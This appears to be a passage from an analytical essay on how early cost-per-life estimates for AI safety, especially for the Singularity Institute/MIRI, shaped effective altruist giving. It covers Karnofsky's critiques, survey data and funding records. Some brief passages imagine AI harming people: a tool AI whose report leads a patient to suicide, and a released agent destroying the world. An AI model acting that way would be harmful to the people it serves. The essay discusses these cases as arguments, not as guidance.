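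One commenter thought Chappell and Thorstad really disagreed about how low the chance of a time of perils is, and would probably have sided with Chappell against any figure below about 1 in 10,000. In this example, the value of the distant future alone is enough to put AI safety ahead of bednets unless that chance is below 1 in 400,000.

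## Would a donation to the Singularity Institute have lowered the risk?

The calculations assumed that money given to the Institute would make AI less dangerous, but a donation could also make no difference or do harm. According to MIRI (2024), the Institute's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and the Institute turned to safety around 2003. By the Institute's own later standards, donations made in 2001 supported a dangerous goal and may have increased the risk.

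### A 1% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of backfiring

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion about choosing a charity, one commenter imagined an effort with a 1% chance of averting extinction and a 0.8% chance of causing it, for a net benefit of 0.2%. With 7 billion people alive, the effort would save 14 million expected lives, compared with 70 million if it had no chance of causing extinction. The commenter thought that dividing the estimate by five hardly mattered when so much was at stake.

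A critic asked how anyone could know that the probabilities weren't reversed. With a 0.8% chance of helping and a 1% chance of backfiring, the same effort would result in a net loss of 14 million expected lives. The critic added that people tend to overestimate how often well-meant actions turn out well.

Another commenter replied that the chances of averting and causing extinction would rarely cancel out. If an effort has a 0.2% chance of averting extinction, its chance of causing extinction must reach 0.198% to cancel 99% of the value. That is true, but it doesn't help a donor who can't tell which chance is larger. Suppose the donor thinks the effort is equally likely to save 14 million lives or cause 14 million deaths. Giving without further research then has an expected value of zero. Doing the research first, and giving only if it shows that the effort would save lives, saves an average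 of 7 million, so the donor should pay for research before funding the effort.

The critic was mainly attacking a charity that worked against nuclear war, and made an exception for the Institute. The critic argued that so many people were trying to build AI, and the result was so likely to be deadly, that a failed attempt at a safe version would leave humanity no worse off. This argument is too generous to the Institute. On Salamon's inputs, humanity had about a 54% chance of surviving AI even without the current work, so it had a great deal to lose. The Institute could also have done harm without building anything, for example by interesting more people in building powerful AI.

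Will Pearson, the LessWrong poster who reran Salamon's numbers, worried that the Institute's work on "clean" AI would leave people less prepared for "messy" AI, which is developed by trial and error. He thought work on messy AI would do little harm if AI turned out to be clean.

On Pearson's numbers, the Institute's work added 1.4 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, and AI had a 60% chance of being messy. If the work also lowered the chance of survival in the messy case by *h* points, its net effect was 1.4 − 0.6*h* points, so a donation would have been a mistake if *h* was above about 2.3. Pearson thought that a whole institute devoted to messy AI would raise the chance of survival in that case by only about 3 points. To do net harm, the Singularity Institute would have had to prevent most of what such a group could achieve, which seems unlikely for an organisation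 with four full-time employees. A smaller harm is more plausible, and at *h* = 1 it would cancel about 40% of the benefit.

### GiveWell's 2011 interview

In early 2011, Karnofsky visited the Institute and interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran its fellowship programme, and several others. They told him that the Institute paid Yudkowsky about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, $50,000, and Salamon $36,000. The fellowships cost about $15,000 a month. The four salaries and a year of fellowships come to $406,000 of roughly $500,000 in yearly costs. The Institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel.

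Not all of the Institute's money paid for work on AI. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality, and Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet. Salamon and Shulman were trying to get the Institute's ideas into academic journals. Other staff and fellows worked on theory, including how a program could keep rewriting its own code without changing its goals.

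Karnofsky asked whether much more money would lead to much more activity, and was told that the Institute had no immediate plans for more money. It liked to keep a small surplus in case it met somebody worth hiring, and a team to build safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. The lack of plans matters more to a donor than the salaries do, because eight lives per dollar is an average for a large effort, and an extra dollar that the Institute has no plan for saves nobody until somebody finds a use for it.

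Karnofsky also wanted to see an achievement that outsiders could recognise, such as a patent or a commercial product. The Institute answered that publishing techniques useful for building AI could work against its mission. That was a sensible precaution, but it removed one of the few ways a donor could have tested the team's ability.

Louie Helm, who became the Institute's director of development that September, later said that describing this as an interview with the Institute was "a complete lie". Helm said that Murray ran a student programme and knew nothing about the Institute's funding needs, and compared the interview to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar, the president, whom to meet, and that Vassar had chosen Murray. Vassar and Willey had also corrected the notes before GiveWell published them. Helm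 admitted not having known any of this. The notes may still understate the Institute's ambitions, but its leaders had the chance to say that it needed more money.

### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

By the following year, Karnofsky no longer thought his doubts came from knowing too little about AI. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued in May 2012 that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, and that if it had one, it would raise the risk.

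The Institute wanted to create what it called Friendly AI, a very powerful AI whose goals fit what people want. Karnofsky imagined that it had a design with a formal proof of safety, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He thought the chance of disaster would still be above 90% if the Institute switched the AI on. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. The designers might have chosen the wrong goals or translated them badly into mathematics, or the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world.

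Karnofsky thought the Institute had ignored a safer approach. Google Maps compares possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He called this kind of software a "tool", and software that carries out the best plan by itself an "agent". The two can do the same calculation and differ only in the last step. A very intelligent tool could help people design a safe agent and test it before using it. He thought that by assuming advanced AI had to be an agent, the Institute was steering people toward the more dangerous kind.

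Karnofsky also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the idea of Friendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant. When Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed the Institute's research, Tallinn hoped for inventions such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AI. Karnofsky compared some of this work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

A donor who trusted the rest of Salamon's calculation could accept both of Karnofsky's figures and still give. The figures leave less than a 10% chance that Friendly AI is relevant and less than a 10% chance that it works, so at most 1% for both. Salamon's corresponding inputs, 40% and 30%, multiply to 12%. Using 1% instead lowers her result from eight lives per dollar to about 0.7, or $1.40 per life, which is still about 400 times cheaper than VillageReach. Karnofsky's figures are only upper limits, so the result could be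 lower still. His claim that the work might increase the risk is a much more serious objection, because no number of lives at stake can justify a donation that makes the risk worse.

Karnofsky had just as many doubts about the organisation. It had published a great deal without clearly answering his basic objections. Its best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its views on Friendly AI. Its staff seemed to consider themselves unusually rational but had few achievements to support this, and they spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009, somebody had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, 22% of that year's budget.

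A donor can judge a vaccine charity by whether its approach has worked before. The Institute was trying to do something new, so Karnofsky had to judge the people running it. He warned that donors tend to think of the successful organisations they have heard of, and so overestimate what an unproven one will achieve.

Supporters often told him that even a weak organisation deserved money if it had a tiny chance of saving the world. He rejected this as Pascal's mugging, and pointed out that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected it too. In the 2011 interview, the Institute had said that it didn't use this argument itself, though others might use it on the Institute's behalf. The Institute therefore needed to show that it had a real chance of success, which included showing that it was competent.

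Karnofsky advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for a future organisation. He thought withholding donations would do more for the Institute's mission than giving, partly because it would push the Institute to improve. He promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words, and said that impressive achievements or clear endorsements could also change his mind.

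### What Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky conceded

Muehlhauser's official reply, including Yudkowsky's contribution, ran to 13,940 words. He had already told Karnofsky that the complaints about past competence were generally correct. In the comments under the critique, he listed what the Institute had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. He wrote that *Nonprofits for Dummies* covered most of this. When he phoned the Institute's advisers after becoming executive director, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

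Muehlhauser also wrote that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting donations because he could see the Institute from the inside "and it wasn't pretty". A few months later, Vassar endorsed the figure of eight lives per dollar in the thread under the summer appeal. By 2012, Muehlhauser was happy to ask for money and could say what it would buy. His own salary, for example, was $48,000 for 60-hour weeks, or $15.38 an hour.

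Yudkowsky at first said that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser disagreed, since many of them cost almost nothing. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. The people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either, but donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser. On this account, an early gift mainly paid for the Institute's survival, and was worth whatever the Institute went on to achieve. Yudkowsky added under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that he had never claimed to be good at managing people, and that anyone who doubted his ability to find the right mathematical problems should probably instead fund a new group that taught rationality.

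Neither of them conceded the point about tool AI. Yudkowsky argued that "just show people the plan" is simple in English but hard to turn into a safe program. For example, a patient might ask a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. A tool might also recommend a DNA sequence as a cancer cure when no human could check why it would work. Its builders would therefore need the same AI safety experts the Institute was trying to recruit. Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world.

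Karnofsky's answer to the seventh team was that people reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would probably ignore the Institute's theory too, so it would be better to find ways of stopping them. This is a good objection to research on Friendly AI, but it doesn't show that tools are a solution. Muehlhauser was right about the incentives, since AI companies now compete to sell agents.

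Karnofsky thanked them both but kept his overall view. He thought that the broader the Institute's mission, the more impressive its team had to be. Nobody else was trying to prove that an AI's goals were safe, so a group that did only that would have little competition. A group that wanted money for everything from theory to public persuasion had to be better than the many other groups that could do some of that work.

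### Steinhardt's alternative

Steinhardt had compared the Institute with an alternative in 2011. He gave it a 0.1% chance of cutting the risk from AI by 90%, and gave people working within mainstream AI research a 30% chance of cutting it by 10%. The expected reductions are

Institute: 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or 0.09% of the risk

mainstream research: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3% of the risk

so mainstream research does about 33 times as much good. The Institute would need a 3.3% chance of success to match it. On Salamon's inputs, all the current work on AI safety removes about 17% of the risk (7.7 points out of 46.1), so Steinhardt's estimate for the Institute is nearly 200 times lower.

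Steinhardt guessed both chances, and the comparison doesn't include costs. If influencing mainstream research cost more than 33 times as much as funding the Institute, the Institute would still do more good per dollar. Mainstream researchers also make AI more capable, which could bring the danger sooner. But the comparison is useful because it compares the Institute with another way of reducing the same risk instead of with VillageReach.

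### What can we tell in hindsight?

Steinhardt and Amodei joined Karnofsky in October 2013 to question Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about their strategy, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", which is close to Pearson's messy case. But MIRI was preparing for a different kind of AI, with safety built in from the start. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing results to some reckless project 30 years later, because he knew of no way to make an arbitrary system safe. Steinhardt replied that with enough technical work, people could add safety later. Amodei doubted that a system was dangerous merely because it contained parts that nobody fully understood.

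The AI that arrived, including ChatGPT, came out of machine learning. MIRI tried a new, engineering-heavy line of research in 2017, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote that it had "largely failed". In its 2024 update, MIRI says that the whole field, including MIRI, has made little progress compared with what is needed.

This is bad news about MIRI's approach, but it is very weak evidence that Salamon's 7% was too high. An effort with a 7% chance of success fails 93% of the time, and one with a 0.07% chance fails 99.93% of the time, so failure is only about 1.07 times as likely under the lower estimate. A reader of the update also pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, too few to show that it can't be solved.

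Pearson's fear that the Institute would suppress work on messy AI doesn't seem to have come true. MIRI helped set up a shared office for other safety groups, including Redwood Research, and often sent engineers there when they didn't suit its own projects.

Most donations from the time of Salamon's talk didn't pay for the research that failed. MIRI describes its main focus from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. LessWrong was one result. Muehlhauser defended this choice in 2012, saying that the Institute first needed enough interested people and several million dollars a year to form a serious research team. The early spending achieved little as preparation for MIRI's own research. If it helped, it probably did so by persuading other people to take the danger seriously.

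MIRI now relies mainly on persuasion. In a 2024 newsletter, MIRI calls public communication and policy change its new top priority. Duleba (2024) states in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim is to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. When Roko asked on the EA Forum what MIRI was doing, a staff member replied that it still did some AI safety research, but much less than before. One MIRI researcher disagreed with the change, arguing that MIRI was best at technical research and that governments lacked good technical arguments.

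This work could also backfire. One reader feared that MIRI would lose credibility if people came to believe AI safety was easier than MIRI had claimed. A permanent halt would give up whatever good advanced AI could do, and MIRI itself says it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligent machines. A donor who thinks the risk is low could reasonably expect a gift to MIRI to do harm.

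MIRI thinks its policy work is very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knows of. The public's reaction in 2023 encouraged it. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and a Senate leader asked experts for their estimates of the chance of doom. But MIRI gives much of the credit for this reaction to the release of ChatGPT and to public warnings by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some of the attention would have come without the Institute, and the donors of 2009 can't take credit for that part.

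## How far did the calculations steer early effective altruist money?

The estimate of eight lives per dollar probably brought in very little money. The Institute depended on a few rich donors, and Thiel, one of the most important, was already giving three years before Salamon's talk. Effective altruists gave to global health much more often than to AI safety. Open Philanthropy, which became the largest funder of AI safety, made AI a priority in 2016 under Karnofsky, who had spent years criticising such estimates.

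The wider habit of comparing AI safety with bednets may have mattered more than the calculations, but its influence is hard to trace. Donors' statements show which arguments they liked, though people often settle on their reasons after they decide. Payment records can rule out arguments made after a gift, but they don't show why the donor gave. Large funders publish more detailed reasons, partly to defend their decisions, and may leave out whatever first drew their staff to the subject.

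### What Wildeford did with his money

In 2011 Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, promised to give to the Institute if the eight-lives figure was true. Two years later, while still a college student, he announced in *Where I'm giving and why* (Wildeford, 2013) that he would donate very little for the time being. He planned to set aside 20% of his income and invest it until he knew more.

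He had given to GiveWell, but thought it now had all the money it needed from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. MIRI was among several groups he could imagine supporting with significant amounts one day, though he didn't mention the estimate of eight lives per dollar. He wasn't yet confident enough to give any of these groups large sums, because he didn't know how well they checked their own progress. Theoretical work worried him most, since people can do a lot of it without learning anything.

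This is consistent with his promise, which depended on the claim being true. But if he had thought there was even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Salamon was right, a gift to MIRI would have saved a life for $125 on average, far less than GiveWell's charities needed. He evidently didn't reason that way, and he also wrote a post called *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes*. More recently, Wildeford has donated to The Future Society, which works on AI governance.

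### What effective altruists gave in 2013

Wildeford also helped conduct a survey of the whole movement. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) found 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists and asked where they had donated in 2013.

| Recipient | Donors | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation (bednets) | 211 | 26% |
| Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (deworming) | 114 | 14% |
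| GiveDirectly (cash for poor families) | 101 | 12% |
| MIRI | 77 | 9% |
| GiveWell's own costs | 46 | 6% |

Fourth place was impressive for a group with so few researchers, but it was a poor result if many of these people believed that a dollar to MIRI did thousands of times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets. At most a quarter of the 332 who said they supported work on the risks of AI gave to MIRI. Some of the rest will have been students with no money to give, and others may have agreed with Karnofsky that the danger was real but the organisation was weak.

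The true share was probably lower than 9%, because the survey team advertised on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell or Giving What We Can. The counts are also inconsistent. The full list of recipients adds up to 764 gifts, but Hurford and colleagues reported that only 213 people gave to any charity and 95 of them to more than one, so they can't have made much more than 500 gifts in total. The ranking is probably sound, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

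The whole sample gave $5.23 million, of which one donor gave about $2 million. The median was $450 and the mean was $8,906. If each of MIRI's 77 donors gave the median amount, MIRI got about $35,000 from them. If their average gift matched the sample's mean, it got about $686,000. Either amount is less than half of MIRI's income that year.

### The Institute's income

In *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong member reviewed the Institute's tax filings and found that donations began to rise steadily in 2006, when large donors arrived. Thiel gave that year and again in 2007, when his $125,000, Robert Zahra's $123,000 and Brian Cartmell's $75,000 made up most of the Institute's donations. The member had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted to being completely wrong.

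The rest of the record comes mainly from the Institute's own reports.

| Period | Income | Largest known sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | More than $323,000 | Thiel, Zahra, Cartmell |
| Year to early 2011 | $500,000 to $700,000 | Thiel, $250,000 |
| March 2012 to February 2013 | About $0.9 million (implied) | |
| March 2013 to February 2014 | $1.66 million | Jed McCaleb, $525,000; Thiel, $250,000; Tallinn, $100,000 |
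| 2014 | $1.24 million | Thiel Foundation, $250,000; McCaleb, $105,000 |
| 2015 | About $1.3 million | Summer appeal, $630,000; winter appeal, $351,000 |

The Institute's 2009 budget was about $540,000, an estimate based on a theft that cost it 22% of its budget. Its income a year or so after the talk was about the same, so there is no sign of a jump. Thiel alone supplied between 36% and 50% of that income, according to figures the Institute gave GiveWell (2011).

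The Tallinn-Evans challenge of December 2010 could raise up to $250,000, a large sum for an organisation of the Institute's size. Half would come from Tallinn and Edwin Evans and half from the donors they matched. But at the end of 2011, a few months after Vassar endorsed Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar, somebody posted a warning on LessWrong titled *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011). By that estimate, the missing $80,000 would have saved 640,000 people. One reader emptied a jar of poker chips set aside for charity, gave $1,850, and advised other donors to read GiveWell's interview with the Institute.

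MIRI's income rose by about 75% in 2013, according to its *2013 in Review* (2014). Much of the increase came from a single gift of cryptocurrency from McCaleb, who had developed the Ripple currency exchange system. McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn together gave more than half of the year's total. Excluding McCaleb's gifts, MIRI raised about $1.13 million in each of 2013 and 2014.

GiveWell tracked $17.36 million in donations to its top charities in 2013, about ten times what MIRI took in. In 2014, it tracked $28.1 million to the charities it recommended, or 23 times MIRI's income. People who chose a charity using cost-per-life figures were mostly using GiveWell's.

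### Why did MIRI's donors give?

In *Donor Story #1* (2014), MIRI called 2013 by far its most successful year for fundraising. To learn what it was doing right, it questioned nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000, and about 35 people answered.

Nearly all the donors gave partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important, and about half mentioned its new technical research. These reasons correspond roughly to the two numbers in the numerator of Salamon's formula, the lives at stake and the chance of making the difference. But MIRI doesn't report any donor citing a price per life.

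Yudkowsky's writing had introduced about 70% of the donors to MIRI. Twenty-one had first come across it through his posts on LessWrong or its predecessor, Overcoming Bias, and four through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his long fan fiction. MIRI found it very hard to raise money from people who had not already spent a lot of time with ideas about rationality, effective altruism or existential risk. It decided to steer new contacts toward those communities before asking them for money.

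This is good evidence that the community mattered, but it doesn't rule out that the calculations had an influence too. Someone who read Yudkowsky for a year would have absorbed "shut up and multiply" along with his other ideas, and might call the mission highly important because of it.

The biggest donors' public statements are short and contain no calculations. Thiel talked about leverage, and Tallinn about having only one chance to get the transition to machines right. McCaleb's reasons appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI matters and other MIRI news*. They start with an argument about how likely powerful AI is, based on an open letter by leading scientists and researchers' broad agreement that AI will probably outperform people at most mental tasks this century. McCaleb published these reasons well after giving the $525,000, so they may not be what prompted the gift.

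The member who studied the tax filings is an unusually clear case of someone changing their mind. They had never donated, and began by pledging to pay for one place at a rationality camp. By the end, they had decided to give more because the Institute spent its money carefully and its conferences had started to make a profit. They were already worried about existential risk, so they only needed the accounts to decide whether this organisation deserved support.

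### Why GiveWell and Giving What We Can left it out

GiveWell looked for charities that were proven, cost-effective and scalable. Karnofsky told the journalist Ezra Klein in a podcast interview (Klein, *Transcript*, 2021) that "scalable" meant more money would help more people. The Against Malaria Foundation was the first charity that seemed to him to meet all three tests really well. Many randomised trials had shown that bed nets work, and the foundation documented their delivery and later went back to check whether families were still using them.

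The Institute could pass only the second test, and only if one accepted its supporters' estimates. Nobody could run a trial to test whether its work prevented extinction, and in 2011 it had no immediate plans for using more money. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky also raised doubts about its competence and the direction of its work.

Giving What We Can also recommended only charities that fought poverty, though one of its members wrote on LessWrong that many members and most of the directors cared about existential risk. But its recommendations relied on good data, and it looked very hard to produce a robust estimate of how much a donation would improve humanity's chances.

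MacAskill gave about half of that year's donations to show support for highly cost-effective charities, such as those that provided bednets and deworming. In *Where I'm giving and why*, his post for the 2013 series, he explained that most of the rest went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had helped to found. He thought that funding a position at Cambridge's new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would be a better use of the money if he had around $70,000 and knew that nobody else would pay for it. That judgment depended on the marginal value of his donation, which he couldn't have worked out from Salamon's average.

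### The conversation of January 2014

Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky on 16 January 2014 to find out where they really disagreed. The transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), starts with Karnofsky accepting their view of the future for the sake of argument. He would assume that settling the stars would create some enormous number of lives, N, and that making this happen was as good as saving N people. (Yudkowsky said that he valued creating a life somewhat less than saving one, though not ten times less.)

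Even so, Karnofsky didn't think donors should single out extinction risks. He preferred to talk about global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could do unprecedented damage worldwide whether or not they killed everyone. He drew a graph of living standards, which were flat for most of history and have risen sharply since the Industrial Revolution. Nobody fully understands why the rise began, so a bad enough disaster might end it for good even if billions of people survived.

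Yudkowsky replied that an event with a 90% chance of permanently preventing humanity from reaching the stars was 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic, but he thought the probabilities were guesses and that, for most of these dangers, extinction was a small part of a much larger risk.

In his view, AI has to compete for money with pandemics and with research on cooling the climate artificially, and a funder should look at all of them. He said his job also required this, because he advised a philanthropist and had to know about many options, while MIRI was a specialised organisation. He therefore didn't want to put everything into the option with the highest expected value.

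According to the summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky thought many arguments for working on global catastrophic risks were "right for the wrong reasons". People kept telling him that existential risk was obviously the most important cause, and when he asked why, they pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. But Bostrom's essay doesn't consider how much money and attention the problem already gets, and if governments were already spending heavily on it, another dollar might do nothing.

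Yudkowsky agreed that the inference couldn't be right as it stood. He said there must be some level of spending on existential risk above which the next dollar should go to something like the Against Malaria Foundation. Muehlhauser said he worked on the problem in large part because it was neglected. All three also agreed that multiplying huge values by tiny probabilities was not the best way to decide, so by early 2014 the heads of MIRI and its main critic had rejected the simplest version of the argument.

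Yudkowsky also asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he started funding work on dangers such as AI and engineered diseases. Karnofsky answered, "Less than Good Ventures has." He called existential risks a great opportunity that had nowhere near enough funding, though he still wanted to check what else was neglected.

### Open Philanthropy chooses AI

Good Ventures was worth billions of dollars, and Karnofsky was already helping it decide what to fund through a project called GiveWell Labs. In August 2014, GiveWell renamed the project Open Philanthropy Project, and it later became a separate organisation. The project dropped GiveWell's rule that a charity must be proven. Karnofsky told Klein that a family giving away a fortune could practise what he called hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many grants that achieve little.

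One of his favourite examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on crop yields in Mexico. It helped start the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving a billion lives. He doubted he would have chosen to fund the research at the time.

Hits-based giving is a form of expected-value reasoning, and a 7% chance of averting extinction would fit it very well. But Karnofsky didn't rank grants by a single calculated number.

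In 2016, Open Philanthropy announced that it would make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky argued that the problem was important, neglected and tractable, and that there was a substantial chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The first three reasons are closer to Salamon's formula than they look. Roughly speaking,

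lives saved per dollar = (lives saved by solving the whole problem × share of it that doubling the spending would solve) ÷ present spending

The three quantities stand for importance, tractability and neglect. As an invented example, suppose that solving AI safety would save 700 million expected lives and that doubling the money spent on it would solve 1% of the problem. If the world already spends $5 million, another $5 million saves 7 million lives, or 1.4 per dollar. If the world already spends $500 million, saving the same 7 million lives takes another $500 million, or 0.014 lives per dollar. Salamon's estimate had no term for what other people were spending, so it would have given the same answer in both cases.

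The claim about timing was also new. Salamon's 80% covered AI arriving at any date, but a forecast for the next 20 years can be proved wrong within the funder's lifetime. The forecast also depends on facts about AI research, which answers part of Karnofsky's earlier complaint that the arguments would have sounded equally good whatever the facts were.

Tractability was still a guess, however, because Open Philanthropy had no more data than Salamon on how much a given sum would lower the risk. It dealt with this uncertainty by spreading its money across many causes, and it kept supporting GiveWell's charities. A funder that believed AI safety was thousands of times better would have been unlikely to do that.

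### The grants to MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, for $500,000. Its staff had strong reservations about MIRI's research, which their technical advisers thought less promising than other work on AI safety. Even so, Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the next year.

Open Philanthropy says its 2017 grant to MIRI was for $3.75 million over three years and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One reason for the grant was a favourable outside review. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the review strengthened the case that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable, given how different it was from everyone else's. Open Philanthropy had also funded several other AI safety groups by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.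 In 2020 it gave MIRI another $7.7 million.

The people who made these decisions thought MIRI was a reasonable long shot. If they had believed that each dollar would save eight lives, they would have expected the first grant to save 4 million people, and it would have been bizarre to hold back the rest of the money for fear of sending the wrong signal.

Beckstead, then a program officer for scientific research, was one of three people whose views the 2016 grant page mainly represents. The others were Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, who was responsible for AI. In 2010, Beckstead had argued with Karnofsky in the comments on GiveWell's blog about one-in-a-billion chances of preventing extinction. Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that the most important thing about our actions, in expectation, is their effect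 on the next millions or billions of years. Beckstead later ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until FTX collapsed in November 2022.

The clearest way the expected-value argument came to influence large sums of money was through Beckstead, over a period of years. He passed on the case for caring about future generations, and had never claimed that MIRI saved eight lives per dollar.

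### What built the funding base?

The case that the calculations steered money is strongest for the years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of advanced AI, in the summer of 2014. Karnofsky was already complaining that January that so many people found the argument from astronomical value decisive. Some of the 332 survey respondents who supported work on AI risk answered in May, so the book can't have persuaded them, and AI itself was not yet very impressive. Many of them had come to effective altruism through LessWrong, where people had been making these calculations for years.

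Early effective altruists didn't have much money. When larger sums arrived, MIRI gave the credit to others. It reported that its own outreach declined in 2014, while public outreach about the same dangers "massively increased", mostly through the efforts of others, including *Superintelligence*, two new organisations, and prominent people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) says much the same, adding a conference that the Future of Life Institute had held in Puerto Rico. After the conference, Musk paid $10 million and Open Philanthropy $1.2 million for a programme of grants to AI safety researchers.

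Musk's gift was twice what MIRI had raised in the previous five years. But only about $170,000 from the programme reached MIRI in 2015, according to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), and its total income barely grew. The new attention brought money to a wider field, much of it at universities, rather than mainly to MIRI, the organisation in Salamon's appeal.

MIRI's own income depended more on personal networks, and on luck about who in them got rich, than on the calculations. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors of at least $500,000, five of whom made or held fortunes in cryptocurrency. One of the five, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had given $5.4 million by April 2026. Thiel's foundation and Tallinn had given about $1.6 million each, and Open Philanthropy $15.9 million, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

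Open Philanthropy, the largest source of money for AI safety, grew out of the global health work that Salamon's figure was supposed to make look minor by comparison. Karnofsky met Moskovitz and Tuna because of GiveWell, and in the 2014 conversation he counted his influence on them among the benefits of having recommended bednets. It seems unlikely that he would have reached AI without years of argument from LessWrong. He had been reading the site since at least 2010, and although its members' numbers didn't convince him, their repeated questions about the Institute kept him looking at the subject.

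In 2025, before renaming itself Coefficient Giving that November, Open Philanthropy offered around $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals. That was about 80 times the Institute's yearly budget at the time of the talk. Tallinn has made single grants of about $500,000 to other AI groups, roughly equal to that yearly budget.

MIRI has grown as well, though unevenly. It took in $1.53 million in 2024 and spent $6.51 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. In its 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, about 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that Tallinn largely funds, added $1.6 million. Early in 2026, MIRI received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*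 (2026). Moskovitz's gift alone was more than MIRI raised from 2010 to 2015. By then AI had become powerful enough that people didn't need a back-of-the-envelope calculation to take it seriously.

MIRI no longer seeks donors who want to know what each dollar will achieve. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), posted on the EA Forum, advises people who want "a specific known product" to give MIRI less. It asks for support from people who will accept many failures for an occasional big success.
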